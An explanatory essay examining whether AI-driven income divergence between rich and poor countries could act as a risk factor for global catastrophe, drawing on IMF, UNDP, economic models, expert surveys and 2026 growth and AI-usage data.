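# Could AI-driven divergence between rich and poor nations raise global catastrophic risk?

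## The question and the steps it depends on

Average incomes differ enormously between countries. Within Asia and the Pacific alone, Singapore's is nearly 200 times Afghanistan's, according to *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) from the United Nations' development agency, UNDP. Economists call these differences between-country inequality, to distinguish them from inequality within a country, and they use the term divergence when the differences widen. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause divergence if the countries that build AI, or use it well, grow much faster than the rest.

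Some researchers and officials fear that the damage would extend beyond incomes. A wider gap might contribute to civil war, state collapse, mass migration or war between states. It might also make it harder for governments to reach the agreements they need to keep AI safe. Whether any of this could noticeably raise the risk of a worldwide catastrophe depends on several causal steps, any of which might not happen.

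### Catastrophes and risk factors

The best-known definition of a global catastrophic risk, from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), is a risk that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. Such a catastrophe need not threaten human survival. The Future of Humanity Institute deliberately left the threshold loose on the book's companion website. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would, as would a disaster costing $10 trillion, even if some region escaped unharmed. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, took 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as the rough threshold.

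The other idea is the risk factor, which the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed from public health for his book *The Precipice* (2020). Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by its causes, such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would vanish if nobody smoked, because smoking is a risk factor for several diseases. Ord asks a similar question about existential risk, which is narrower than global catastrophic risk and covers human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. His main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk this century at about one in six and thinks that removing great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it, or more than one percentage point. Both numbers are his judgement rather than measurements.

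An income gap between countries does not directly kill people, so it could affect the chance of a global catastrophe only as a risk factor. It is also unclear whether the gap would raise or lower that chance. Ord allows that a variable can raise risk over part of its range and lower it over another. National income may be one such variable, since a government with more money can pay for both disease surveillance and missiles.

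### Becoming poorer and falling behind

As a rich country pulls ahead, a poor one can become poorer, or it can keep growing and still fall behind. An invented example shows how much these outcomes can differ. A rich country has an average income of $50,000 and a poor one has $2,000. Without AI, the rich country would grow 1.5% a year and the poor one 4%. With AI, they grow 3% and 4.5%. In the harsher case in the last row of the table, AI takes over work that the poor country used to sell abroad, and the poor country's income shrinks by 1% a year.

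| Illustration | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio | Absolute gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | $50,000 | $2,000 | 25 | $48,000 |
| After 20 years without AI | $67,300 | $4,400 | 15 | $63,000 |
| After 20 years with AI, both growing | $90,300 | $4,800 | 19 | $85,500 |
| After 20 years with AI, poor country shrinking | $90,300 | $1,600 | 55 | $88,700 |

When both countries grow with AI, people in the poor one end up about $440 a head better off than they would have been without it. The ratio of incomes still falls, from 25 to about 19, but without AI it would have fallen to about 15, so AI slows relative convergence but doesn't stop it. The absolute gap grows in every case, and would under almost any realistic assumption, because 1.5% growth on $50,000 adds $750, and the poor country would have to grow by 37.5% in a year to add as much.

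The absolute gap is nearly the same in the two AI cases, $85,500 and $88,700, even though people in the growing poor country earn three times as much as people in the shrinking one.

The distinction between falling incomes and falling behind matters because their supposed ways of causing trouble differ. When incomes fall, a government collects less tax with which to pay its soldiers, and a young man gives up less by joining a militia. Neither has to happen in a country that grows by 4.5% a year. Falling behind, if it causes trouble at all, does so in other ways. It can make emigration more rewarding and shift military and bargaining power towards the rich state, and it may breed resentment. Proving that a collapse in coffee prices leads to fighting would therefore not prove that slow relative decline does. A country can experience both, though, because its average income may rise while one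 region or trade, such as a city that depends on call centres, loses most of its earnings.

### The chain and its arithmetic

For AI-driven divergence to raise global catastrophic risk, AI must first widen the gap between rich and poor nations, or at least slow its closing. The wider gap must then do harm, either locally, through war, state collapse or disorderly migration, or internationally, by making governments less willing to cooperate against shared dangers. Finally, that harm must make a global catastrophe more likely. This last step has some support. The Future of Humanity Institute observed that much of the damage from many kinds of disaster comes through the disruption of social order, so the risk of social collapse affects the risks from pandemics and nuclear terrorism.

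These steps multiply. For a single route, such as civil war:

added risk = (rise in the chance of a wider gap because of AI) × (rise in the chance of civil war because of the wider gap) × (rise in the chance of a global catastrophe because of the civil war)

The total is the sum of such products over all the routes. To see what the multiplication does, suppose that AI raises the chance of a much wider gap by 50 percentage points, that the wider gap raises the chance of some harm by 10 points, and that the harm raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 points. The added risk is then 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. If the wider gap turns out to raise the chance of harm by only 1 point, the result drops to one in ten thousand, however sure everyone is that AI will widen the gap. (The inputs are made up and estimate nothing.)

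Each factor measures a change. The middle factor, for example, depends on how many more civil wars would break out because the gap had widened, not on how common they already are in poor countries. A factor can also be negative. If AI leaves a poor country richer than it would have been, and richer countries fight fewer civil wars, then that route lowers the risk. The sum is a fair approximation only while the probabilities are small and the routes are separate. If the routes overlap, an analyst could easily double-count a war that also drives out refugees. The formula covers only the effects AI has through the income gap, so it leaves out more direct dangers, such as AI that helps someone design a pathogen.

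*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022) took a similar approach to great-power conflict, splitting it into pathways and giving the steps probabilities. It was written by a former researcher at the charity Founders Pledge who writes online as poppinfresh. The estimates were about 35% for a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, about 10% for a war deadlier than the Second World War, and between 0.1% and 1% for a war that kills everyone. Adding up the pathways gave a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential disaster before 2100. Poppinfresh expected further research to change some of the inputs tenfold. The model also omits the effect of international tension on cooperation and weapons development, because poppinfresh was too unsure how this pathway works to put numbers on it. It closely resembles the pathway from AI-driven divergence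 to failed cooperation, so a precise figure is unlikely there too.

### How researchers test the links

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but this correlation cannot show that poverty causes war. War destroys income, so war may cause poverty instead. A third factor, such as a weak and corrupt state, may both keep a country poor and provoke rebellion. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, encounter the same two problems in research linking inequality within countries to bad health, low trust and crime.

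The usual remedy is a natural experiment, which uses an outside event that changes incomes for reasons unrelated to local politics. Examples are a drought in a country of rain-fed farms, or a fall in the world price of coffee, which local growers and rebels can't control. Researchers compare fighting before and after the event, both in places it hit hard and in similar places it hardly touched. If fighting rises mainly where incomes fell, a corrupt state is a poor explanation, because the state was just as corrupt the year before.

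The method assumes that the event affects conflict only through income, which no statistical test can fully check. A drought may also push herders onto farmers' land, and then the fighting that follows is partly about grazing. Natural experiments also mostly capture sudden shocks, a limit that bears directly on AI. It is hard to find an outside event that imposes twenty years of slow relative decline on one country and spares its neighbour, so they provide much more evidence about the effects of becoming poorer than about the effects of falling behind other countries.

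Researchers usually record a civil conflict when fighting between a government and an organised group inside the state causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and a civil war when it causes at least 1,000. The threshold can change a study's result, because the causes of a small insurgency may differ from the causes of its growth into a war. Both thresholds are far below a global catastrophe. A war that just reached 1,000 deaths would have to become ten thousand times deadlier to kill 10 million people in a year. Battle deaths exclude deaths from hunger and disease, so they understate a war's toll, but almost certainly not by a factor of ten thousand.

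### Who voices the worry

Most official warnings concern inequality rather than catastrophe. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), which announced a report on the subject, UNDP warned that AI could erode half a century of gains by poorer countries in income, health and education. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that, without international cooperation, AI could widen global inequality (UN News, 2026). His remarks on peace and security have emphasized other risks. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, he pointed to AI-enabled targeting, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and deepfakes that could derail diplomacy (UN News, 2025). Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, has come closer to linking divergence to catastrophe. He told reporters in Geneva that rising inequality between countries would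 spill over into security and undocumented migration, and that wealthy countries would suffer too (Khaleej Times, 2025). That remark leaves open whether such harm could lead to a global catastrophe.

Scholars who connect inequality with catastrophe often focus on inequality within countries rather than between them. Schmidt and Juijn argue, "somewhat speculatively", that greater income inequality could raise existential risk, but they study inequality inside rich countries, largely set global inequality aside, and say that domestic inequality matters in ways that do not apply globally. *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a preprint that Jehn (2026) announced in March, goes further and claims that inequality is already a risk factor for global catastrophe. It argues that inequality erodes trust, so that societies share less information and find it harder to act together,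 and that it also damages democracies, which seem to invest most in preventing such disasters. This argument, too, is mainly about what happens within a society. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, does deal with rich and poor countries. She holds that nobody can properly understand global catastrophic risk without considering global justice, and her case is climate change, where the countries that contributed least to the problem tend to be the most vulnerable. Because her argument concerns who produces a danger and who bears it, it supports the worry about cooperation more than the worry about war.

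AI specialists' views are easier to establish, because Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers in the next round. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both take practical, cost-effective precautions.

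"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" ranked fourth of the 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three each scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes and 11% with precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% picked it as one of their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often.

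That is a high rating, but it gives only weak support to the worry about poor countries. The definition given to the experts referred to power and resources concentrating in "certain entities or groups", and a respondent could well have pictured a few companies or a would-be dictator. The threshold for catastrophe was also lower than Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures, since more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a lasting slide into authoritarian rule was enough. The severity rating came from 80 people, because only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk rated it, and specialists may be unusually alarmed by their own subject. Of the experts whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 79% were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa.

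Another of the top risks, "competitive dynamics", bears more directly on failed cooperation. It covers races among AI developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, and the experts put its chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6%, or 7% with precautions. But it concerns the rivals leading the race, not the countries they leave behind. Saeri and colleagues describe all these percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

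## How AI could make rich countries pull further ahead

The absolute income gap between rich and poor countries will probably grow with or without AI, so the economic debate is mostly about the ratio of their incomes. AI increases that ratio if it raises incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poor ones. Earlier technologies did this even as they spread faster than ever.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces 25 major technologies of the past 200 years through 139 countries and estimates how long each took to reach a country and how intensively people there then used it. The average delay was 42 years, and it shrank over time, most of all in poor countries. But non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and this gap was larger for more recent inventions.

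The average income of Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put only the differences in technology diffusion into a growth model, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.9. Technologies reached non-Western countries late, which explains a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence. The twentieth-century divergence is explained by those countries using the technologies less once they had them. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use lagged, but possible causes include missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that block a technology.

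A new chatbot can reach Lagos on the same day as London, but as with twentieth-century technologies, early access may not help much if fewer people in Lagos have the equipment, training or kind of work that makes it useful. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* describes a capability gap, because rich countries can do more with AI, and a vulnerability gap, because poor countries have less money to retrain or support people who lose work. It cites One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools without trained teachers, local-language material or reliable connections, so many of them sat unused. UNDP accepts that AI could also let poor countries skip stages of development, but expects the forces pulling countries apart to dominate unless governments intervene. This is a judgement about the balance of several mechanisms, each of which faces opposing forces.

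### Exposure, preparedness and access

The most detailed estimates by country group come from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They give each region three scores. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index, from 0 to 1, of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the ability to obtain chips, data and AI software. The scores determine how much AI raises total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Relative to the United States, the rule is:

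productivity gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × US exposure) × access

The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and the low-income group scores 0.35, so a low-income country with the American mix of jobs would get only 45% of the American productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which regions trade, invest and lend to one another. The table shows how much higher GDP is after ten years than without AI, assuming every region has full access. AI raises American productivity over the decade by 4.3% in the high case and 1.5% in the low case.

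| Region | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

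The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, but the effect on the income ratio is small. If AI raises American income by 5.4% and a poor country's by 2.7% over ten years, a ratio of 25 becomes about 25.7. The poor country could cancel the difference by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year. Poor countries fall further behind, but every region still ends up richer than it would have been without AI.

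How far the gap widens depends heavily on the assumed size of the AI boom. The high case is well below one estimate that Cerutti and colleagues cite, a 6.8% productivity gain over ten years based on cost savings measured in 2023 studies. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) suggested that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, slightly more than the high case implies. UNDP has mentioned 2 points or more. If the gains in the table were ten times larger and nothing else changed, the ratio of 25 would become about 30.

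Two further scenarios change the scores of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. In the first, restrictions on AI technology halve these countries' access to it. Their GDP gains drop by about 1 percentage point on average, and the American gain is more than three times that of the low-income group. In the second, each country becomes as well prepared as the best in its group, which raises emerging Asia's preparedness score from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63. This narrows the difference in gains but does not remove it.

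The unequal outcome follows largely from the rule, which assigns poor countries smaller productivity gains before the trade and investment model runs. The rule is plausible. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that AI helps knowledge-intensive industries most in the short run, and that well-prepared countries gain more. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also notes that poorer countries have few knowledge-intensive services for AI to improve.

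But counting existing jobs probably underestimates AI's value where experts are scarce. A country with few radiologists has few radiology jobs, so its exposure score is low. Yet software that reads scans could give a district without a specialist a service that nobody there had before, whereas in Boston it saves some of a specialist's time. UNDP lists this kind of disease screening among AI's possible benefits, along with AI tutors and apps that identify crop pests, but does not estimate whether these benefits would outweigh the advantages of rich countries. Cerutti and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from Kenya, where the mobile payment system M-Pesa brought transfers, savings and loans to people who had never had a bank branch nearby.

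M-Pesa needed little more than a phone, however, while many uses of AI also need internet access and digital skills. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, according to UNDP, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend making AI easier to learn and use in countries with low levels of human capital, rather than only widening access to it. AI that understands speech may reduce the skill required, which could help poor countries do better than the preparedness index implies.

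Low exposure to AI also protects workers. A chatbot can't take over the work of someone who hoes maize or sells vegetables. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) puts the share of exposed tasks at 3.3% in South Sudan and 61.6% in China. Exposed tasks in low-income countries lean more towards replacing workers than helping them, but they make up a smaller share of all work. Through this mechanism, the poorest countries are more likely to miss a boom than to suffer a slump.

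### Machines that compete with cheap labour

Poor countries have attracted factories partly because their workers are cheap, an advantage that shrinks as machines get cheaper. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, another IMF working paper, built a model of what happens next. It has one rich and one poor region, which produce output with this function:

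Y = A × K^α × [e^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) × (b × Z)^((σ−1)/σ)]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is labour, and Z is the stock of "robots", including AI software. A is general productivity, and b is the productivity of robots. The constants α and e set the weight of each input. In the basic version, the regions differ only in A, which makes the rich region 15 times richer than the poor one, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Robots initially account for 4% of the rich region's income. The model represents the AI revolution as a doubling of b in both regions.

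The results turn on σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of a robot, firms use 1% more robots per worker when σ is 1, and 3% more when σ is 3. Between regions, the rule becomes:

(robots per worker in the rich region) ÷ (robots per worker in the poor region) = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

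Suppose wages are ten times higher in the rich region. With σ at 1, the rich region has ten times as many robots per worker, and robots earn 4% of income in both regions. Doubling the robots' productivity raises both regions' GDP by the same percentage, so the income ratio does not change. With σ at 3, the rich region has a thousand times as many robots per worker. The poor region has so few that they earn only about 0.04% of its income, so making them more productive adds little to its GDP. In Alonso and colleagues' own calculation with σ at 3, GDP per head eventually rises by 39% in the rich region and by much less in the poor one. The rich region's gain drops to 23% when robots replace only unskilled workers and differences in education account for part of the initial income difference.

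Alonso and colleagues did not estimate σ rigorously. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturers used about 1.65% more robots per worker where wages were 1% higher. This pattern, together with changes over time, suggested a value between 1.5 and 3. The data cover industrial robots, so they provide little evidence about how easily a language model can replace an accountant.

Capital flows could leave the poor region worse off for a while. With σ at 3, robots become so profitable in the rich region that savers in the poor one send their money there. Capital then becomes scarcer in the poor region, and its GDP and wages fall before they recover. Closing the border to capital prevents most of the slump, but the poor region's savers can then no longer buy a stake in the rich region's robots, so they lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

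The later IMF paper casts doubt on this outflow. In Cerutti and colleagues' simulations, AI raises productivity more in industries that sell mainly at home, including health care and education, than in internationally traded industries as a whole, and the gains in these home industries are largest in rich countries. Services there get cheaper, rich countries' currencies lose value in real terms, and their exports become more competitive. Rich countries also invest more, but their net exports rise by a larger amount, so they borrow less from abroad or lend more. The direction of capital flows therefore depends on which industries AI improves, so any prediction that AI will pull investment out of poor countries is uncertain.

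Alonso and colleagues find a permanent loss only when they add a second good and a second kind of worker to their model. The poor region, where 98% of workers are unskilled, specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers easily, so the price of that good falls. The poor region's exports then buy fewer imports (its terms of trade worsen). The region also has less reason to invest, and its GDP falls permanently when σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, is high.

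This result reverses if robots replace skilled workers instead. Alonso and colleagues note that the relative price of the poor region's good would then rise. In the IMF research that Cerutti and colleagues use, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 26% in low-income countries, because AI overlaps more with office work than with manual work. The most alarming result in the 2020 paper therefore applies much better to cheap, capable physical robots than to language models.

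Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, give a similar warning using a simpler model. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, and a poor country earns its income by exporting labour-intensive goods. An invention that lets capital take over some of labour's tasks raises α. World output grows, but labour gets a smaller share of it, and workers lose overall unless K/L exceeds e^(1/(1−α)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If α is one third, that threshold is about 4.5. Firms profit from using the invention once K/L exceeds 1, so in this example, when the ratio is between 1 and about 4.5, they would adopt it even though it cuts wages and makes the labour-exporting country poorer.

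Workers harmed by AI may recover over time, because the higher return on capital encourages people to accumulate more of it, which raises the demand for labour. In a model with only capital and labour, and with an interest rate that returns to its old level, workers end up better off. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can still lose in the long run if natural resources are scarce enough to limit this accumulation. They make a similar argument about resources. AI that helps the world use less oil would be good for the climate but could impoverish countries that pay for food with oil revenue.

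### The loss of service exports

Many poor and middle-income countries sell services that AI can already partly perform, such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts and writing software. A client abroad could replace the contractor with an AI agent. UNDP lists call centres among the exposed businesses, and highlights Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers in vulnerable sectors could lose their jobs without their governments having the money to help them.

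Contractors can use AI agents as well. A call centre in Manila that handles twice as many calls per employee might lower its price, win more clients and keep its staff. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose firms buy AI agents from foreign suppliers. The agents cost less than local workers, and the supplier and buyer bargain over how to split the saving. The model's bleak results apply once wages have fallen to the lowest level people will accept, because further displacement then leaves workers without paid hours. Exporters can still avoid these results, because cheaper production lets them expand and earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. Using Brazilian accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that extra adoption by exporters is certain to reduce the country's real value added only if the supplier's bargaining share is above about 0.66. Below that, the outcome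 depends on how much the agents cost to run.

The calculation holds the world price of exports fixed, but if call centres everywhere adopt the same AI agents, competition will probably lower the price of handling a call. In the model, a lower export price makes it harder to preserve either income or consumption. Total demand might still grow. Alonso and colleagues suggest, outside their model, that new technology could extend global supply chains further into services, bringing poor regions into the world economy sooner.

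Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that manufacturing exports, which drove East Asia's rise, will work as well for the countries that come next. They propose a broader strategy that uses digital technology in farming and domestic services and favours inventions that make workers more useful. Public spending on schools and infrastructure would employ people now and make it easier to use technology later. Rich countries largely decide what kinds of AI get built, which limits the strategy, but poor countries can still adapt the products to economies with plenty of labour.

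### Profits and tax revenue

AI can also move income abroad when no job was ever outsourced. Levy Yeyati's example is an accounting firm with only local clients. It starts using a foreign AI agent, and part of each client's fee now goes to the agent's supplier. When trade balances, the country's income is:

income = tradable output × (1 − AI share of tradable revenue) ÷ (tradables' share of spending + local services' share of spending × AI share of service revenue)

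Each AI share is the part of revenue that goes to foreign suppliers. Suppose that tradables make up 30% of spending and local services that can use AI make up 40%, and that neither sector buys any AI at first. The local services then begin to pay 10% of their revenue to foreign suppliers. The denominator rises from 0.30 to 0.34. If tradable output stays the same, income falls by about 12%, although the payments equal only 4% of spending. The country must earn the foreign currency for those payments with its tradable goods, and an accountant with local clients does nothing to expand them. (These shares are invented for illustration.)

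People may still be able to buy more, because AI makes local services cheaper, but this depends on how much of the saving the AI supplier keeps. In Levy Yeyati's calculation for Brazil, further adoption in local services reduces real value added if the supplier's bargaining share is above about 0.15, even if the supplier's own costs are close to zero. Below that share, real value added can still fall if the AI agents cost too much to run. Levy Yeyati does not observe bargaining shares or suppliers' costs, so the calculation cannot show whether Brazil would gain or lose. Suppliers could also gain power over time. Once local workers have lost the skills to do the job without AI, switching back costs more, so the supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

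Korinek and Stiglitz expect a small number of "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries to serve the whole world, because digital technologies tend towards natural monopoly. The governments of those countries are best placed to tax the profits. Governments in the customers' countries may also lose income tax revenue if AI replaces workers there. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base, although it might raise growth. For a weak state, the lost revenue could matter more than its income relative to that of rich countries.

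If several suppliers offer similar agents, however, competition pushes prices down towards what the agents cost to run, and customers keep more of the saving. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that rapid catching up can't be ruled out, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained an advanced model at relatively low cost and released it openly. Even with cheap models, some money would still go abroad to buy or rent chips. A country whose pension funds hold shares in AI companies would get some of the profits back, but Cerutti and colleagues' model doesn't include foreign ownership, so their table shows neither the profits that leave a country nor those that return through shareholdings.

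### If machines could do almost all work

None of these estimates describes an economy where AI and robots can do nearly everything people do. Cerutti and colleagues assume productivity gains of a few per cent. Alonso and colleagues assume that machines, which start with a small share of income, become twice as productive. Levy Yeyati assumes that only humans work in one sector, such as personal care.

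Korinek and Stiglitz briefly consider an extreme case where capital is a perfect substitute for labour and production also needs natural resources. A worker can then earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same job. More machines push wages down in the short run. In the long run, if people keep building machines until the return on capital falls back to its usual level, wages stop rising with productivity and all further gains go to the owners of natural resources.

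Full automation would therefore not favour every rich country over every poor one. A poor country with large mineral deposits could do well if its own citizens owned them and AI did not make the minerals unnecessary. A populous country that had few resources and owned none of the machines would have the most to lose, because its cheap labour would no longer attract investors.

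## What has happened to the gap so far

The economic models describe what happens once AI has made whole economies more productive. As of late 2026, little of that productivity gain has arrived, and AI has changed countries' relative incomes mainly through trade in hardware. A few countries buy enormous quantities of chips and servers, and a few others make them.

### Growth in 2026

In October 2026 the IMF found that 32 economies accounted for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April (Associated Press, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026). Six months is too short for a slow change in productivity to have caused this drop, and an energy crisis was hitting poor countries at the same time, so the drop isn't good evidence that a small group of AI leaders is leaving everyone else behind.

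War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF expects oil to cost 41% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Energy importers with little involvement in the AI industry, including many low-income countries, face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. Some oil exporters are doing even worse because the war has disrupted their production and shipping. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10% this year.

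Shrinking economies also lower the count if the IMF means 95% of net growth, as seems likely. Suppose the growing economies add 110 units of output and the shrinking ones lose 10, for net growth of 100. The biggest contributors then have to supply only 95 of the 110 units, so many small economies drop out of the count even though their growth hasn't slowed.

The 32 countries are also not all rich. At purchasing-power prices, China produces about a fifth of world output and India about a twelfth. If they grow by 4.5% and 7.0%, as the IMF forecasts, together they would supply nearly half of the world's growth.

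A better sign of AI's influence is how countries' growth compared with the IMF's forecasts. In the first quarter of 2026, the top exporters of AI hardware (South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand) beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*. South Korea depends on energy from the Middle East, yet it grew at an annualised rate of 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%. A poor country with the same energy bill and no chip industry had no comparable source of growth to offset it, so AI has already widened some gaps.

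But Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are middle-income countries. In July the IMF raised Vietnam's 2026 growth forecast to 7.5% because of its technology exports, and in October it also raised Mexico's forecast because the country supplies hardware (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The boom is helping these countries catch up with the rich ones and pull away from the poorest.

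The boom could also end quickly. The Associated Press reported that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The IMF's forecasts assume the boom will moderate. If American companies stopped building data centres, Malaysia would lose orders long before anyone knew whether AI had raised productivity in American offices.

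The IMF's totals for the two broad groups of countries show no reversal of catch-up growth. The last row is the difference between the first two.

| GDP growth | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced economies | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Developing economies' growth lead over advanced economies shrinks in 2026 and then recovers as energy supplies return. Their population grows roughly 1 percentage point faster, so their income per head outgrows that of advanced economies by well under 1 point this year. China and India dominate the developing-economy average, so it may not show that dozens of smaller countries are falling behind.

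### Convergence before AI

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries did not grow faster than rich ones on average. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that this changed in the mid-1990s. The convergence is "unconditional" because poorer countries grew faster on average even before adjusting for differences in schooling, institutions or investment. The change came mainly from faster growth in developing countries rather than slower growth in rich ones. Growth in poor countries also became steadier.

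Kremer, Willis and You (2022), in *Converging to Convergence*, also found a shift towards convergence, but a slow one, at less than 1% a year. Even at 1%, an income ratio of 25 to 1 would take about 70 years to fall to 5 to 1.

Since then it has weakened, at least outside China and India. The World Bank calculated in January 2025 that income per head in other developing countries had grown about half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich countries since 2014. The pandemic made things worse. Global GDP per person in 2025 was 10% above its pre-pandemic level, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, but the World Bank found that about one in four developing economies were still poorer per head than in 2019.

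Convergence has stalled if each country counts equally and China and India are left out. It has continued if each person counts equally, because India alone has more than a sixth of the world's population and is growing three times as fast as the United States. Generative AI did not cause the stall, which began years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so anyone who simply compared the 2020s with the 2000s would wrongly blame AI for it.

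### Who uses AI

UNDP estimates that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. Those 840 million users are only roughly 12% of the population of developing countries, which have about five-sixths of the world's people. The other 360 million are about 26% of the population of rich countries, so someone in a rich country is on average about twice as likely to use AI. The gap is much wider between the richest and poorest countries. UNDP reports that two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones.

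A count of users treats a student who asks one question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Usage logs are better for this, and the most detailed public ones come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations and gave each country a score:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

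A score of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age people in the countries covered. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India had the second-largest share of all use, at 7.2%, but its score implies that it had about 27% of the working-age people. Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria.

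The gap has since widened a little. The top 20 countries' share of per-person use, summed across all countries, rose from 45% in August 2025 to 48% in February 2026, according to the March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026). Within the United States, by contrast, states with low use were catching up. The June edition mostly covers other subjects, but it ranks Australia first in the world, with more than six times the use its population would predict, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). In August 2025, Australia's use was 4.1 times the predicted level.

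Because the index measures shares, a country's score can fall even when its use grows. If Nigerians used Claude twice as much as before while the world used it three times as much, Nigeria's score would drop by a third. Relative use matters for the income gap, although absolute use is what matters for a clinic in Lagos.

The early lead might also compound. In Anthropic's March data, the success rate of conversations was about 4 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, after adjustment for task, country and other differences. That could mean people learn by using AI, in which case countries that start late have more to learn. It could equally mean that skilled people signed up first and disappointed users left.

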